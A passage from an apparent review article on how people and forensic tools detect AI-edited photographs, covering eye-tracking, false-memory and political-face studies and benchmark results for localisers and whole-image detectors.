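People might miss small edits because they never look at them, or because they look and see nothing wrong. Deng (2026), in *Attention Capture Is Not Detection*, tried to separate these explanations by tracking viewers' eyes with webcams. Deng used an AI editor to make four versions of each of 60 photographs. The edits covered either 5–10% or 25–40% of the image, and the new object either suited the scene or did not. In one photograph, a dog became a cat or a toaster, or a bed became an ottoman or a surfboard. Every pixel outside the edited region came from the original. Each of 59 participants saw one version of each photograph, sometimes the unedited one, and said whether AI had modified it.

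Participants looked at the edited region in 81% of the edited-image trials, yet they gave the right answer in only about half of those trials. Psychologists call this error "looking but failing to see". In a well-known example, 83% of radiologists searching lung scans for nodules failed to report a picture of a gorilla inserted into the scans, although most of those who missed it had looked directly at it.

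People spent about 16% of their viewing time on small edits and 60% on large ones. Even the small edits received more viewing time than their share of the image would predict. Whether the new object suited the scene made no measurable difference to where people looked, but an unsuitable object roughly doubled the odds that they would correctly call the image modified.

These results call for some caution. Webcam tracking is imprecise, and 12.4% of recorded gaze points fell outside the image. The statistical model also did not account for some photographs being harder than others, which tends to make effects look more certain than they are. Accounting for this changed the estimates for people's answers only slightly, and the main effects remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

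Deng's finding seems to conflict with Nightingale and colleagues' 2017 results, in which implausible edits were easier to catch in one experiment and harder in the other. But "plausible" means different things in the two studies. Nightingale's implausible edits broke the laws of physics, for example by putting a shadow on the wrong side of a face, while Deng's broke expectations about what belongs in a scene. People can easily overlook a wrong shadow, but they know that toasters don't belong on beds.

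A political edit is usually plausible in both ways. People under arrest sometimes cry, and a stern official often stands behind a president. A viewer could look straight at either edit and have no reason to doubt it. Training people to look more carefully would therefore help only with edits that contain a visible flaw.

### Altered faces and political judgment

Even unedited faces affect political judgments. Todorov, Mandisodza and colleagues (2005), in *Inferences of Competence from Faces Predict Election Outcomes*, asked people which of two congressional candidates looked more competent. The candidate who looked more competent won 68.8% of the 2004 Senate races. People could make this judgment after seeing the faces for one second, which gives someone editing a photo a reason to change a face. The correlation does not show that the faces won the votes, since a party may put its most polished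 candidates in the races it expects to win.

Bailenson, Iyengar and colleagues (2008), in *Facial similarity between voters and candidates causes influence*, tested the effect of altering the face itself. They used morphing software to blend a voter's own photograph into a candidate's, so that the candidate looked slightly like that voter. Other voters saw the same candidate blended with a stranger. Any difference in the voters' preferences came from an edit they had not noticed.

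Bailenson and colleagues ran three experiments around real elections. In the first, during the 2006 race for governor of Florida, voters across the United States saw Charlie Crist and Jim Davis, whom most of them did not know, and clearly preferred the candidate whose face had been blended with their own. The second, a week before the 2004 presidential election, used George W. Bush and John Kerry. The blending had no effect on strong supporters of either party, but it swayed independents and people with weak party loyalties. The third used possible candidates for the 2008 presidential election and varied their policies as well as their faces. Party and policy had much more influence than facial similarity, which mattered mainly for unfamiliar candidates.

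Good Authority's *Do voters choose candidates who look like them* interprets these results as evidence that a candidate's appearance has little effect, which seems right for a presidential election. Voters have seen the candidates thousands of times and usually know which party they support. The results are more worrying for a local race, where one photograph on a leaflet may be most of what a voter knows about a candidate. Even in a local race, a campaign would need a photograph of each voter. The experiments also measured preferences right after people saw the pictures, so they do not show whether the effect would last until polling day.

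Research on skin tone is closer to the arrest photograph, in which Levy Armstrong's skin appeared darker than in the original. Messing, Jabon and Plaut (2016), in *Bias in the Flesh*, measured how dark Barack Obama's skin looked in advertisements from the 2008 presidential campaign. Darker images were more common in negative advertisements, especially those that linked him to crime. That pattern could come from deliberate darkening or from the gloomy lighting typical of attack advertisements. In a separate experiment, they showed people a lighter or a darker version of the same picture of Obama. The darker one brought negative stereotypes of Black people to mind more readily, even though Obama was already very famous. The experiment didn't measure how people would vote, so it supports Levy Armstrong's objection to the darkening but doesn't show how much harm it did.

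### False memories

A viewer who has already seen the original might seem to be safe, but an edit can interfere with the memory of it. Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Human Memories*, tested this with 200 people in the United States. The procedure was as follows:

1. Everyone looked through 24 unedited photographs for two minutes. They included everyday scenes, news pictures and documentary images.
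2. Everyone played Pac-Man for two minutes.
3. Participants then saw a second set of 24 visuals, which depended on their group. One group of about 50 saw the same photographs again, and another saw a set in which AI had edited 12 of them. The other two groups saw short AI-generated videos made from the unedited or the edited photographs.
4. Everyone answered a question about each original photograph, with the relevant detail covered up. One asked whether the bride had been smiling.

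Some edits changed a person's expression, ethnicity or gender. Others added a military vehicle to a scene or removed signs of melting ice. On questions about the 12 photographs that had edited versions, people who had seen those versions gave false answers 31.4% of the time, compared with 18.9% for people who had seen only the unedited photographs. That is about one and a half more errors out of 12, or about 0.8 standard deviations, which is large for a psychology experiment. Videos made from the edited photographs raised the rate to 38.7%.

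Among the still images, edits to people had the biggest effect, raising false answers from 19.0% to 41.8%. Edits to objects raised them only from 15.6% to 20.9%. With just 12 edited photographs divided among three categories, the difference may depend on the particular pictures. Participants' scepticism towards the media and familiarity with AI filters were not significantly related to their errors. Pataranutaporn and colleagues stress that people were more confident in their false memories, but this was clear only for the videos of edited photographs. For edited stills, the increase over the control group was small and not statistically significant.

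The design leaves open what kind of error people made. They saw two similar sets of pictures a few minutes apart and then had to say what was in the first. Some may have remembered both versions of the bride but forgotten which came first, without forming any lasting belief about a wedding. The study did not test them again a day or a month later.

Older research suggests that doctored photographs, combined with other prompting, can create false memories. Nightingale and colleagues cite experiments in which people came to remember a childhood balloon ride that never happened, or meeting Bugs Bunny, a Warner Brothers character, at Disneyland. Pataranutaporn and colleagues describe the strongest of these results, in which half the participants formed a complete or partial false memory after seeing a fake photograph of their own childhood and going through three interviews with guided imagery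 exercises. People scrolling past a news photograph don't go through a comparable process.

The false-memory experiment is most relevant to people who see the true picture first, since those who see only the altered version have no accurate memory to distort. People who saw Homeland Security Secretary Noem's post before the White House's, for example, might still have later remembered tears despite having seen the calm version.

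### Labels and corrections

Pataranutaporn and colleagues labelled the second set of pictures as enhanced with AI, and false memories rose anyway. They conclude that a passive label may not be enough. But every group saw the label, including the one whose pictures had not been edited, so the experiment cannot show whether the label reduced the effect, increased it or made no difference. The label was also vague, since "enhanced" could mean that someone had brightened the colours, and it did not mention that the bride's expression had changed. A label that named the change might work better, but the experiment did not test one.

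People can accept a correction and still keep the attitude it should have removed. In *Belief Echoes* (2016), the political scientist Emily Thorson had people read a damaging false claim about a political candidate and then a correction. They believed the correction but still thought less of the candidate than people who had never read the claim. Thorson tested written claims, and the effect could be stronger or weaker with photographs. A picture may leave a more vivid impression than a sentence, but a correction that puts the original next to the edit shows people exactly what changed, which a written correction cannot always do. None of the experiments on altered faces or false memories described here showed people the original afterwards and then asked for their opinion again.

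## Finding the edited region: spliced patches and regenerated images

Viewers can look straight at an edit and miss it if its content is plausible. Forgery localisers instead rely on the faint, regular patterns that a camera leaves in its photographs, which an edit can disturb even when it looks perfect.

The patterns come from the way a camera makes a picture. Light passes through a slightly flawed lens and a mosaic of red, green and blue filters before it reaches a sensor, where manufacturing defects add faint noise. Each point on the sensor records only one colour, so the camera estimates the other two from neighbouring points. It then adjusts the colours and usually saves the picture as a JPEG, a format that discards some fine detail. These steps leave similar traces across the frame. A patch from another source has different traces or none, and a localiser marks the area where the traces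 differ.

### Compression gaps and noise fingerprints

Kwon, Nam and colleagues (2021), in *Learning JPEG Compression Artifacts for Image Manipulation Detection and Localization*, built a localiser called CAT-Net that detects traces of JPEG compression. JPEG software divides a picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and describes each block with 64 numbers that measure how strongly various coarse and fine patterns appear in it. It then divides each number by a step size and rounds the result, which saves space but loses information. An edited photograph has usually been compressed twice, in the camera and when the editor saved it.

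Rounding a number twice with different steps can leave gaps in the values it takes. Suppose the camera uses a step of 7 for one of the 64 numbers and the editing software uses a step of 2. The first save leaves only multiples of 7, such as 0, 7, 14 and 21. Dividing these by 2 gives 0, 3.5, 7 and 10.5, which round to 0, 4, 7 and 11. Values such as 1, 2, 5 and 6 never occur, and over thousands of blocks the gaps form a regular pattern.

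A new patch has no such gaps because it has gone through only the second save. This usually holds even if the patch came from another JPEG file, since its old blocks line up with the photograph's in only one of 64 possible positions. A count over the whole picture would mix the two kinds of block, and nobody knows in advance which blocks to count separately. Kwon and colleagues therefore trained a neural network that processes the JPEG numbers and their positions in one stream and the ordinary pixels in another, then combines the two to mark the suspicious region.

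In *TruFor*, Guillaro, Cozzolino and colleagues (2022) used a broader signal. They trained a network on 24,757 unedited photographs from 1,475 camera models to turn any photograph into a "noise fingerprint", a map that suppresses the scene and highlights traces of processing. They trained it to give matching outputs for small crops with the same camera model, position in the frame and editing history, and different outputs for other crops. The editing histories were 512 combinations of steps such as resizing and compression. This stage used no forgeries, so the fingerprint is not tied to any editing tool.

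A second network, which does learn from forged images, combines the fingerprint with the picture to produce a map of anomalies. Authentic areas can also have unusual noise, so TruFor produces another map that estimates how reliable the anomaly map is at each point, and a single score for the whole image. If the score indicates an authentic photograph, Guillaro and colleagues advise users to discard the anomaly map because it then shows only random oddities.

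### How an AI editor redraws a photograph

The camera's traces survive only where the camera's pixels do, and many AI editors replace every pixel. A typical edit works like this:

1. The user gives the model a photograph, an instruction and, in some tools, a mask.
2. An encoder compresses the photograph into a latent code, a much smaller grid of numbers that describes its content. Stable Diffusion 2, for example, turns 512 by 512 pixels into a 64 by 64 grid with four numbers at each point, which is 48 times fewer numbers.
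3. The model changes part of the code, typically by replacing it with random noise and then removing the noise in steps that follow the instruction.
4. A decoder turns the whole code back into pixels, including the areas that the user wanted to keep.
5. Some tools, such as Adobe Firefly in Photoshop, then paste the new region into the original with a softened border, which makes a spliced edit. Without this step, the result is a full regeneration.

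When a model regenerates the whole image, the wall behind an edited face looks the same, but the decoder has redrawn it. The compressed code keeps little of the original sensor noise or JPEG compression traces, so the decoder cannot restore them. The wall and the face now come from the same process, so there is no border between camera pixels and generated pixels for the localiser to find.

In *DiffusionPrint*, Giakoumoglou and Papadopoulos (2026) measured this effect in three families of image model by comparing the amount of fine detail in real patches, the same patches after the models had redrawn them, and patches that the models had generated. Redrawing removed much of the fine detail from the real patches and made them statistically more like the generated ones.

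An edit may still leave a trace at its border. *Order within Chaos* (2026) proposes that changing a latent code may disturb the relationships between neighbouring pixels near the edge of an edit, and uses this as a clue to locate the edit.

### The same edits in both forms

Mareen, Karageorgiou and colleagues (2026) tested localisers on spliced edits and full regenerations in *TGIF2*. From 3,124 photographs, they made 271,788 edits with six AI models: Adobe Firefly, Stable Diffusion 2, its successor SDXL and three versions of the newer FLUX.1. In most edits, the model replaced an object with another of the same type, such as a cat with a generated cat. In the others, it refilled a rectangle of random size and position without a text prompt. Where possible, Mareen and colleagues saved each result both as a spliced edit and as a full regeneration.

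They then ran eight existing localisers. Only three did well on the spliced edits: CAT-Net, TruFor and MMFusion, which also combines several forensic signals. The other five had average pixel F1 scores of 0.18 or lower. All eight failed on full regenerations. The scores of the best three were as follows:

| Localiser | Spliced, object | Spliced, random rectangle | Regenerated, object | Regenerated, random rectangle |
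|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAT-Net | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| TruFor | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.22 | 0.08 |
| MMFusion | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.20 | 0.06 |

Averaged over both types of region, scores fell from 0.89 on spliced edits to 0.02 on regenerated images for CAT-Net, from 0.75 to 0.14 for TruFor and from 0.64 to 0.13 for MMFusion. The averages cover somewhat different editing models, because Firefly produced only spliced edits and the test set has no spliced edits from SDXL. This does not explain the drop, because on object edits by Stable Diffusion 2, which appear in both forms, scores still fell from 0.89 to 0.04 for CAT-Net and from 0.83 to 0.19 for TruFor.

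Redrawing had the opposite effect on the human viewers in Nebioglu and colleagues' experiment, who caught more full regenerations than spliced edits.

TGIF2 leaves out very small objects, so it does not test changes as small as a tear. It also calculates F1 only on edited images, so the scores do not show how often a localiser would mark part of an authentic photograph.

Resaving a file makes even spliced edits difficult to locate. Mareen, Karageorgiou and colleagues (2024) resaved spliced edits from *TGIF*, an earlier, smaller version of the test set, as JPEGs at quality 80. On edits by Stable Diffusion 2, this cut CAT-Net's F1 from 0.87 to 0.05 and TruFor's from 0.83 to 0.32. Social networks compress and resize uploaded pictures, as Guillaro and colleagues point out. A localiser might therefore find an edit easily in the editor's own file but miss it in the copy that a fact-checker downloads.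 Routine AI enhancement, such as sharpening or enlarging a photograph, also weakens the traces.

### Retraining on regenerated images

The localisers in these tests were trained on older kinds of forgery, so they might have failed on fully regenerated images only because they lacked suitable training. Mareen and colleagues checked this by retraining TruFor and MMFusion on regenerated images from TGIF2. The average F1 of both rose to about 0.75, so a fully regenerated image does contain some information about where the edit is.

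The improvement was mostly limited to models whose edits were in the localisers' training data. When Mareen and colleagues retrained TruFor only on object edits by FLUX.1, its overlap score was between 0.70 and 0.83 on new FLUX.1 edits, but 0.14 on edits by SDXL and 0.07 on edits by Stable Diffusion 2. The retrained localiser had apparently learned the traces of one model family, a problem that also affects whole-image detectors. A fact-checker who receives an anonymous picture does not know which model edited it, and that model may have been released after the localiser was trained.

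TruFor's performance also varied between image generators, even after it was retrained on edits from all of them. It scored 0.87 on object edits by the fastest version of FLUX.1 but only 0.49 on those by Stable Diffusion 2. Mareen and colleagues suspected that differences in image quality caused the gap, but their quality measures did not explain it.

### Marking the likeliest object

The random rectangles test whether a localiser responds to traces of editing or to the picture's content. Traces do not depend on what the edited region contains, so a localiser that relies on them should do about as well on a rectangle of background as on a cat. A localiser that has learned to mark prominent objects will do worse on the rectangle.

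After retraining on object edits alone, TruFor located edited rectangles much less accurately than edited objects for some image generators. On regenerated images from Stable Diffusion 2, its F1 was 0.50 for objects and 0.23 for rectangles. On those from one version of FLUX.1, it was 0.69 for objects and 0.46 for rectangles, but on SDXL there was almost no difference. In one photograph, the generator had redrawn a rectangle in the background and visibly changed a sign. TruFor missed the rectangle and marked an unedited tennis racket, although its training set had contained no edited tennis rackets.

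Adding random rectangles to the training set reduced this bias without making the localisers worse at finding edited objects. In the table, the original TruFor and MMFusion were also biased, doing worse on spliced rectangles than on spliced objects, whereas the original CAT-Net did slightly better on rectangles.

Object bias is a particular problem with photographs of people. In the picture of Nekima Levy Armstrong's arrest, she is the most prominent object. A localiser that marked her whole figure would seem to have found the edit, but it might have marked the same area in the unedited photograph. A useful localiser would mark her face in the altered version and nothing in the original.

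The same bias complicates a more encouraging result. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LocateEdit-Bench*, collected 231,000 edits by four newer models that need only a written instruction and no mask. The best localiser trained on edits by all four was SegFormer, a general image-segmentation network with no forensic component. It reached an F1 of 0.87 when calculated over the pooled pixels of all images, or 0.83 when averaged across individual images. Wu and colleagues conclude that localisers need to understand the content of an image, which is also the idea behind localisers guided by meaning.

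However, Wu and colleagues' definition of the edited region may favour SegFormer. These editors do not use masks, so the correct answer was another AI model's outline of the object named in each instruction. A network could therefore score well by guessing which object was most likely to be edited. Guessing cannot be the whole explanation, because most of the localisers did worse on editors missing from their training, and the most likely object does not depend on the editor. The test set has no random regions, so it cannot show how much of the score comes from guessing.

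### New localisers in 2026

Giakoumoglou and Papadopoulos tried to replace the camera traces that full regeneration destroys. Their method, DiffusionPrint, swaps TruFor's noise fingerprint for one that learns to separate real content that a model has redrawn from content that the model invented. It learns from two kinds of paired patches:

- A real patch and a version of it that an image model has redrawn without changing what it shows. Giving both the same output teaches the network to ignore the effects of redrawing.
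- An AI-generated patch and a replacement that the same model generated in the same place. Giving these the same output teaches the network what the model's inventions have in common.

The training also pushes the outputs for real and generated patches apart, and concentrates on the pairs that are hardest to separate.

Giakoumoglou and Papadopoulos then retrained TruFor on regenerated object edits, once with its own fingerprint and once with theirs, DiffusionPrint. On edits made with one version of FLUX.1, DiffusionPrint raised F1 from 0.69 to 0.83 for objects and from 0.46 to 0.74 for random rectangles, which were absent from training. On rectangles regenerated by Stable Diffusion 2, it raised F1 only from 0.23 to 0.25. The localiser still had some bias towards objects, and in one failure it marked a prominent unedited object instead of the edited region.

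A version of the fingerprint trained without any FLUX.1 images did nearly as well. This is a limited test of how TruFor handles unfamiliar editors, because the rest of the model still learned from FLUX.1 edits. A stricter test would exclude an editor from every stage of training.

Lee, Jeon and colleagues (2026) report a stricter comparison in *Less Supervision, Better Generalization*, using localisers trained only on edits by Stable Diffusion 1.5. TruFor's F1 was 0.71 on edits by that model and 0.10 on edits by FLUX.1. Lee and colleagues attribute the drop to the training masks, which label everything outside the edited region as authentic even when the editor has redrawn it. Training on these labels teaches a localiser to ignore traces that might have helped it locate edits by other models.

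Their alternative, ReGFLoW, is trained only on whether each image is real or fake. To help locate the edit, it passes the image through Stable Diffusion's encoder and decoder and measures how much each area changes, since AI-generated content usually changes less than real content. ReGFLoW scored 0.49 on the familiar model and 0.29 on FLUX.1, so its score drops less on an unfamiliar editor, but it is inaccurate on both. Lee and colleagues' explanation may not account for TruFor's drop, either. According to Mareen and colleagues, the edits in this test set are all spliced, so most of the pixels outside the masks are authentic. The localisers may instead have learned the traces of a single editor.

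*EDGER* (Le-Phan, Le and colleagues, 2026) covers only spliced edits, leaving out full regenerations because it is hard to define an edited region when the model has generated the whole image. It focuses on image size, because many localisers first shrink a photograph to a fixed size, which can erase a small edit.

EDGER divides the photograph into tiles at full resolution. One part looks for the blurred or resampled border of a pasted patch, and another estimates whether each tile looks AI-generated. The second part helps when a patch covers an entire tile, leaving no border in it. Le-Phan and colleagues tested EDGER on 3,043 spliced images, ranging from about 100,000 pixels to more than 100 million, made with editing methods absent from the training. EDGER's average overlap score was 0.59. CAT-Net, trained on the same data, reached 0.35 on tiles and 0.29 on shrunken images.

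DiffusionPrint and EDGER therefore address different kinds of edit, but a person checking a picture usually does not know which kind it contains. Giakoumoglou and Papadopoulos suggest future work on a localiser that would combine camera traces with traces of AI generation, so that users would not have to know the kind of edit in advance.

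## Whole-image detectors on small edits

Whole-image detectors, including commercial services such as Hive and Sightengine, give each image a single score that can warn of editing. A reliable warning would give a fact-checker with an anonymous picture enough reason to look for the original, even without showing where the edit is. But a small edit has very little effect on the score unless the editing tool has also changed the rest of the image.

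### Why one score favours large changes

In a toy model of the problem, a detector cuts an image into 256 equal patches, gives each one a suspicion score, and adds up the scores. In an authentic photograph, the scores vary randomly and independently around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. In an edited patch, the average score is 1 instead of 0.

Random ups and downs partly cancel in a sum, so the total for an authentic photograph has a standard deviation of 16, the square root of 256. Editing k patches raises the expected total by k. To find the AUC, take a random edited image and a random authentic one and subtract the second total from the first. The difference has an average of k and a standard deviation of 16 × √2, or about 22.6. The AUC is the probability that this difference is positive:

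AUC = Φ(k ÷ 22.6)

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a normally distributed variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below x.

| Edited patches | Share of the image | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1% | 55% |
| 13 | 5% | 72% |
| 26 | 10% | 87% |
| 51 | 20% | 99% |

The edited patches in the table are all equally suspicious, and only their number changes. With a threshold that flags 5% of authentic photographs, the detector catches about 94% of images with 51 edited patches and about 7% of images with three, which is barely more than the false-positive rate.

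Many detectors shrink every image to a small square, often 224 by 224 pixels, and some then divide the square into 256 patches of 14 by 14 pixels. A face 300 pixels wide and 400 high in a 4000 by 3000 photograph shrinks to about 17 by 30 pixels, the area of about two and a half patches. A tear track 12 pixels wide shrinks to less than one pixel, so resizing may remove the evidence of an edit before the detector scores the image.

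Instead of adding evidence across patches, a detector could score an image by its most suspicious patch. With three edited patches, this rule gives an AUC of about 53%, slightly worse than adding. But if each edited patch were three standard deviations more suspicious than an authentic one, the rule would give about 92%, compared with 65% for adding. A small edit is therefore detectable if its evidence is strong and the detector doesn't dilute it with evidence from the rest of the image.

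In the same model, an editor that shifted all 256 patches by only a fifth of a standard deviation would raise the total by 51, and the AUC would again be 99%. A full regeneration does something similar, because it leaves a faint pattern across the whole image. This pattern, the editor's trace, does not depend on what the user asked the editor to change.

### Detectors trained on fully AI-made images

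Pandolfini, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Localized Deepfakes*, measured how detection depends on the size of an edit. They tested three detectors, trained only to separate real photographs from fully AI-made images, on 337,272 edited images and 30,620 real ones. Each detector shrank the whole image and scored it in one pass, as in the toy model.

When the edit replaced less than 5% of the image, all three detectors were close to guessing. They did substantially better when it replaced more than 20%. The best detector, built on an image model called DINOv3, did as well on edits covering about 65% of the image as it did on fully AI-made images. An older version, DINOv2, needed edits covering more than 80% to do the same.

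The editing tools varied along with the size of the edits. Edits made by Adobe Firefly and three versions of FLUX.1 covered 5.5% of the image on average, while those made by four other tools, including LaMa and BrushNet, covered 56%. All three detectors had AUCs between 41% and 49% on the Firefly and FLUX.1 edits. These tools also produce more convincing detail than the other four, which may partly explain the poor results on small edits. A cleaner test would have used the same tools for small and large edits.

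Another result from Pandolfini and colleagues suggests that the size of an edit matters much less when the editor redraws the whole image. In Mareen and colleagues' TGIF collection, the edited regions often cover less than a fifth of the picture. The DINOv3 detector still had an AUC of 96% on full regenerations by Stable Diffusion 2 and 92% on those by SDXL. When the test also included the spliced edits, its AUC was 69%.

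### Putting the original pixels back

Nebioglu and colleagues tested this with the two kinds of edit they had shown to human viewers, full regenerations and spliced edits. Their method, Inpainting Exchange, turns a full regeneration into a spliced edit by restoring the original pixels around the AI-made patch. A detector that responds to the patch should score both versions about equally. The test set contains 30,000 originals, each with a full regeneration and a spliced edit.

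Hive's accuracy fell from 91% on full regenerations to 55% on spliced edits, and Sightengine's fell from 93% to 56%. Guessing would give 50%. Nebioglu and colleagues tested each service on only 1,000 images, but the drop is far too large to be due to chance. Accuracy fell because both services missed most of the spliced edits, while neither flagged more real photographs. Hive caught 83% of the full regenerations but only 10% of the spliced edits.

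The most revealing part of the experiment used a detector called Corvi2023, which responds to regular patterns in fine detail. Nebioglu and colleagues varied the content and the background separately and recorded how often the detector flagged each version as fake:

- It flagged 1% of the real photographs.
- It flagged 91% of real photographs that had only passed through an image model's encoder and decoder, with no edit at all.
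- It flagged 89% of the full regenerations.
- It flagged 88% of the images with a redrawn background after the original content had gone back into the edited region.
- It flagged 11% of the spliced edits, in which the content was fake and the background original.

Removing all the fake content lowered Corvi2023's detection rate by one percentage point, while removing the redrawn background lowered it by 78 points. The detector was responding almost entirely to parts of the picture that the edit was not meant to change.

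An ordinary user can get past such detectors without trying to. Corvi2023 was 58% accurate on unmodified output from Photoshop's Generative Fill, which splices its edits into the original image.

The detector that coped best with spliced edits was B-Free, whose training was designed to avoid shortcuts like this. The share of edits it caught depended on their size as follows:

| Share of the image edited | Full regenerations caught | Spliced edits caught |
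|---|---|---|
| 0–5% | 95% | 51% |
| 10–20% | 98% | 65% |
| 20–40% | 99.5% | 90% |
| Over 40% | 100% | 99% |

As the toy model predicts, the size of the edit hardly matters when the evidence covers the whole image but matters a great deal when the evidence is confined to the edited patch.

B-Free's 51% is well above chance, although Nebioglu and colleagues describe it as chance. It is a true-positive rate, and B-Free wrongly flagged only about 3% of the real photographs. Random guessing at that false-positive rate would catch about 3% of the edits. B-Free therefore finds real evidence in many small patches, though it misses half of them. Half of the test set's edits cover less than 5% of the image, and many of those must be larger than a face in a wide news photograph.

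Training on spliced edits helped only a little. A detector trained on full regenerations alone correctly classified 57% of the spliced test images. Training it on an equal mix of full regenerations and spliced edits raised this to 68%, but its accuracy was 58% on spliced edits made by FLUX.1, whose images were not in its training data.

### Small changes to how a person comes across

Those edits came mostly from older tools that fill a marked region. Gupta and colleagues tested detectors on edits closer to the political ones. These came from their MultiFakeVerse collection of minimal changes meant, for example, to make someone look naive, proud or remorseful. Google's Gemini made most of these edits from written instructions.

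Four published detectors were first tested without retraining. CnnSpot labelled every image as real, so its accuracy was 100% on real photographs, 0% on edits and 50% overall, counting the two classes equally. TruFor also reached 50% overall, and SIDA, a detector built on a vision-language model, reached 56%. AntifakePrompt did best, at 67%, but it wrongly flagged more than a third of the real photographs.

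Gupta and colleagues also showed 18 people 50 images, half of them edited. The participants were right 61.67% of the time. They also had to say whether the edit had changed a person, an object or the scene, and their answers overlapped with the correct ones by only about 25%. With so few people and images, this is a rough estimate, but it is close to the results of larger experiments on human viewers.

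After retraining on images from the collection, CnnSpot classified about 95.9% of images correctly and SIDA about 94.0%. CnnSpot had caught no edits before retraining, but now it caught 98% of them and still identified 94% of the real photographs as real. This would be a remarkable success if it meant that CnnSpot had learned to recognize a false look of remorse.

There are reasons to doubt it. The retrained SIDA could rarely find the edits that it flagged: its average overlap score was 0.25, up from 0.13 before retraining. The editing models were the same in training and testing, so a detector could have scored well by learning their traces. The original and edited images also had an average structural similarity of 0.58, where 1 means identical, although the instructions told the editors to change nothing else. Gupta and colleagues read that figure as a sign of well-targeted edits, but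 it could equally mean that the editors had altered much of the picture. (Their other measure, a signal-to-noise ratio of 66 decibels, would mean that the two images were almost identical, and it is hard to see how both can be right.)

### Near-perfect scores on one editor

The best evidence on what retrained detectors learn comes from *Seeing the Edit* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026). It uses edits by Nano-Banana, a Google model that changes a photograph according to a written instruction and redraws the whole image. The paper's main test set has 1,950 edits and 1,950 authentic photographs, nearly all of them the originals of those edits. The edits are of 13 types, such as adding an object, changing someone's clothing or age, and replacing text, and each changes only part of the scene.

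Nano-Banana outputs PNG files in a few fixed sizes, while the authentic photographs were camera JPEGs in many sizes. A detector could have separated the two groups by file type alone. Nguyen and colleagues therefore resized and compressed both groups in nearly the same way, then checked that simple file properties no longer distinguished them.

The best published detector on this test without retraining was SIDA, with an AUC of 58.0%. PIM, a forgery localiser that models the relationships a camera creates between neighbouring pixels, had 57.4%, and TruFor had 47.3%. At their normal thresholds, SIDA flagged almost nothing (3% of the edits and 1% of the authentic photographs), while PIM flagged almost everything (94% and 89%).

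Nguyen and colleagues then retrained three localisers on 10,000 Nano-Banana edits and their originals. AUC rose to 99.1% for TruFor, 98.7% for PIM and 100.0% for MVSS-Net, which combines noise and edge patterns at several scales. They also trained a small vision-language model to give only a verdict and boxes around the edited regions, and its AUC was 93.1%.

The retrained detectors did just as well on kinds of edit missing from their training. Nguyen and colleagues held back three types: changing a person's expression, moving an object and changing a font. On these, the AUC was 99.1% for TruFor, 98.8% for PIM, 100.0% for MVSS-Net and 91.3% for the vision-language model. An altered expression is the central change in the photograph of Nekima Levy Armstrong's arrest, so this looks like the ability a fact-checker would want.

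However, the vision-language model detected edits that had left visible evidence about as often as those marked as having left none (60% and 59%). It detected edits covering less than a tenth of the image slightly more often than those covering more than a quarter, the reverse of what the toy model predicts when the evidence is in the edited patches. For 65% of the edits it flagged, its box covered the whole image.

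### Undoing the edit

Nguyen and colleagues designed a trace test to find out what the detectors were responding to. They made several versions of 630 edited photographs and resized and compressed every version identically. Each version isolates one possible source of evidence. The arrest photograph can illustrate them, if we imagine that Nano-Banana had made the edit:

- The edited image is the editor's complete output, with the crying face and a redrawn background.
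- The undone edit is the editor's output with the calm face from the original pasted back in. The picture again shows what the camera recorded, but the background is still the redrawn one.
- The patch alone is the original photograph with only the crying face pasted in, which makes it a spliced edit.
- The seam control is the original with its own calm face pasted back in, after that face has gone through the same resizing and compression as the edit. It tests whether the act of pasting leaves a detectable border.

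The pasted region includes the intended edit and any other pixels that visibly changed. Each score below is the AUC for separating one version from the originals.

| Detector | Edited image | Undone edit | Patch alone | Seam control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruFor, retrained | 96.4% | 82.4% | 71.9% | 49.0% |
| MVSS-Net, retrained | 100.0% | 98.5% | 92.1% | 50.7% |
| Vision-language model, trained on the edits | 88.0% | 69.9% | 63.8% | 53.2% |
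| TruFor, as published | 48.6% | 52.1% | 50.4% | 49.7% |

A detector of false content should score about 50% on the undone edits, because they contain none, but the retrained MVSS-Net scored 98.5%. All three trained detectors did better on images with no remaining edit than on images with the entire edit on an authentic background. Scores on the seam controls were close to 50%, so the pasting does not explain the results.

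The scores for the patch alone are well above 50%, but they don't show that the detectors also respond to content. Nano-Banana generated the pixels in the patch, so the patch carries the editor's trace too. The patches were also fairly large. In a later version of the test, with 296 photographs, the pasted region covered a median of 23% of the image. The test does not show how well the detectors would do on a patch that covers 1%.

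MVSS-Net's score of 92.1% on the patch alone is the most promising figure in the table. The detector scores an image by its most suspicious pixel, so the authentic background does not dilute the evidence. This resembles the alternative rule in the toy model, which works well when the evidence in a patch is strong. A detector of this kind could perhaps catch small spliced edits by an editor it was trained on, but this would need testing on small patches.

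The retrained localisers also marked areas that the edit had not changed. TruFor marked 17% of the unchanged pixels far from the edited region, up from 7% before retraining. MVSS-Net marked 14% after retraining.

The trace may be a watermark. Google adds an invisible one, SynthID, to Nano-Banana's images, and the detectors could have learned to respond to it. Nguyen and colleagues could not read the watermark, so they tested this indirectly. A watermark should survive ordinary processing, but TruFor's AUC on the undone edits fell from 82.4% to 50.9% when each side of the images was shrunk to a quarter of its length. MVSS-Net's AUC was still 91.4%, so its signal could be the watermark.

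They then trained TruFor and MVSS-Net afresh on 450 edits by Alibaba's Qwen-Image-Edit, which they ran without a watermark. Both reached an AUC of 80.4% on new edits by the same editor, and they scored 63.4% and 61.2% respectively on undone edits. An editor can therefore leave a detectable trace without a watermark, though Nano-Banana's watermark may still add to the trace in its edits.

### The same photographs, a different editor

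If the detectors had learned to detect edits, changing the editor should make little difference. Nguyen and colleagues gave Qwen-Image-Edit 390 photographs that Nano-Banana had already edited, with the same instructions. The AUCs of the detectors trained on Nano-Banana edits were as follows:

| Detector | Nano-Banana edits | Qwen edits |
|---|---|---|
| TruFor | 94.1% | 41.2% |
| MVSS-Net | 100.0% | 69.0% |
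| PIM | 93.2% | 70.3% |

The photographs and the requested changes were the same in both columns, so the drop must come from the difference between the editors. The detectors would also be less useful in practice than an AUC of 70% suggests. At its normal threshold, MVSS-Net caught 1.5% of the Qwen edits. PIM caught 43%, but it also flagged 15% of the authentic photographs.

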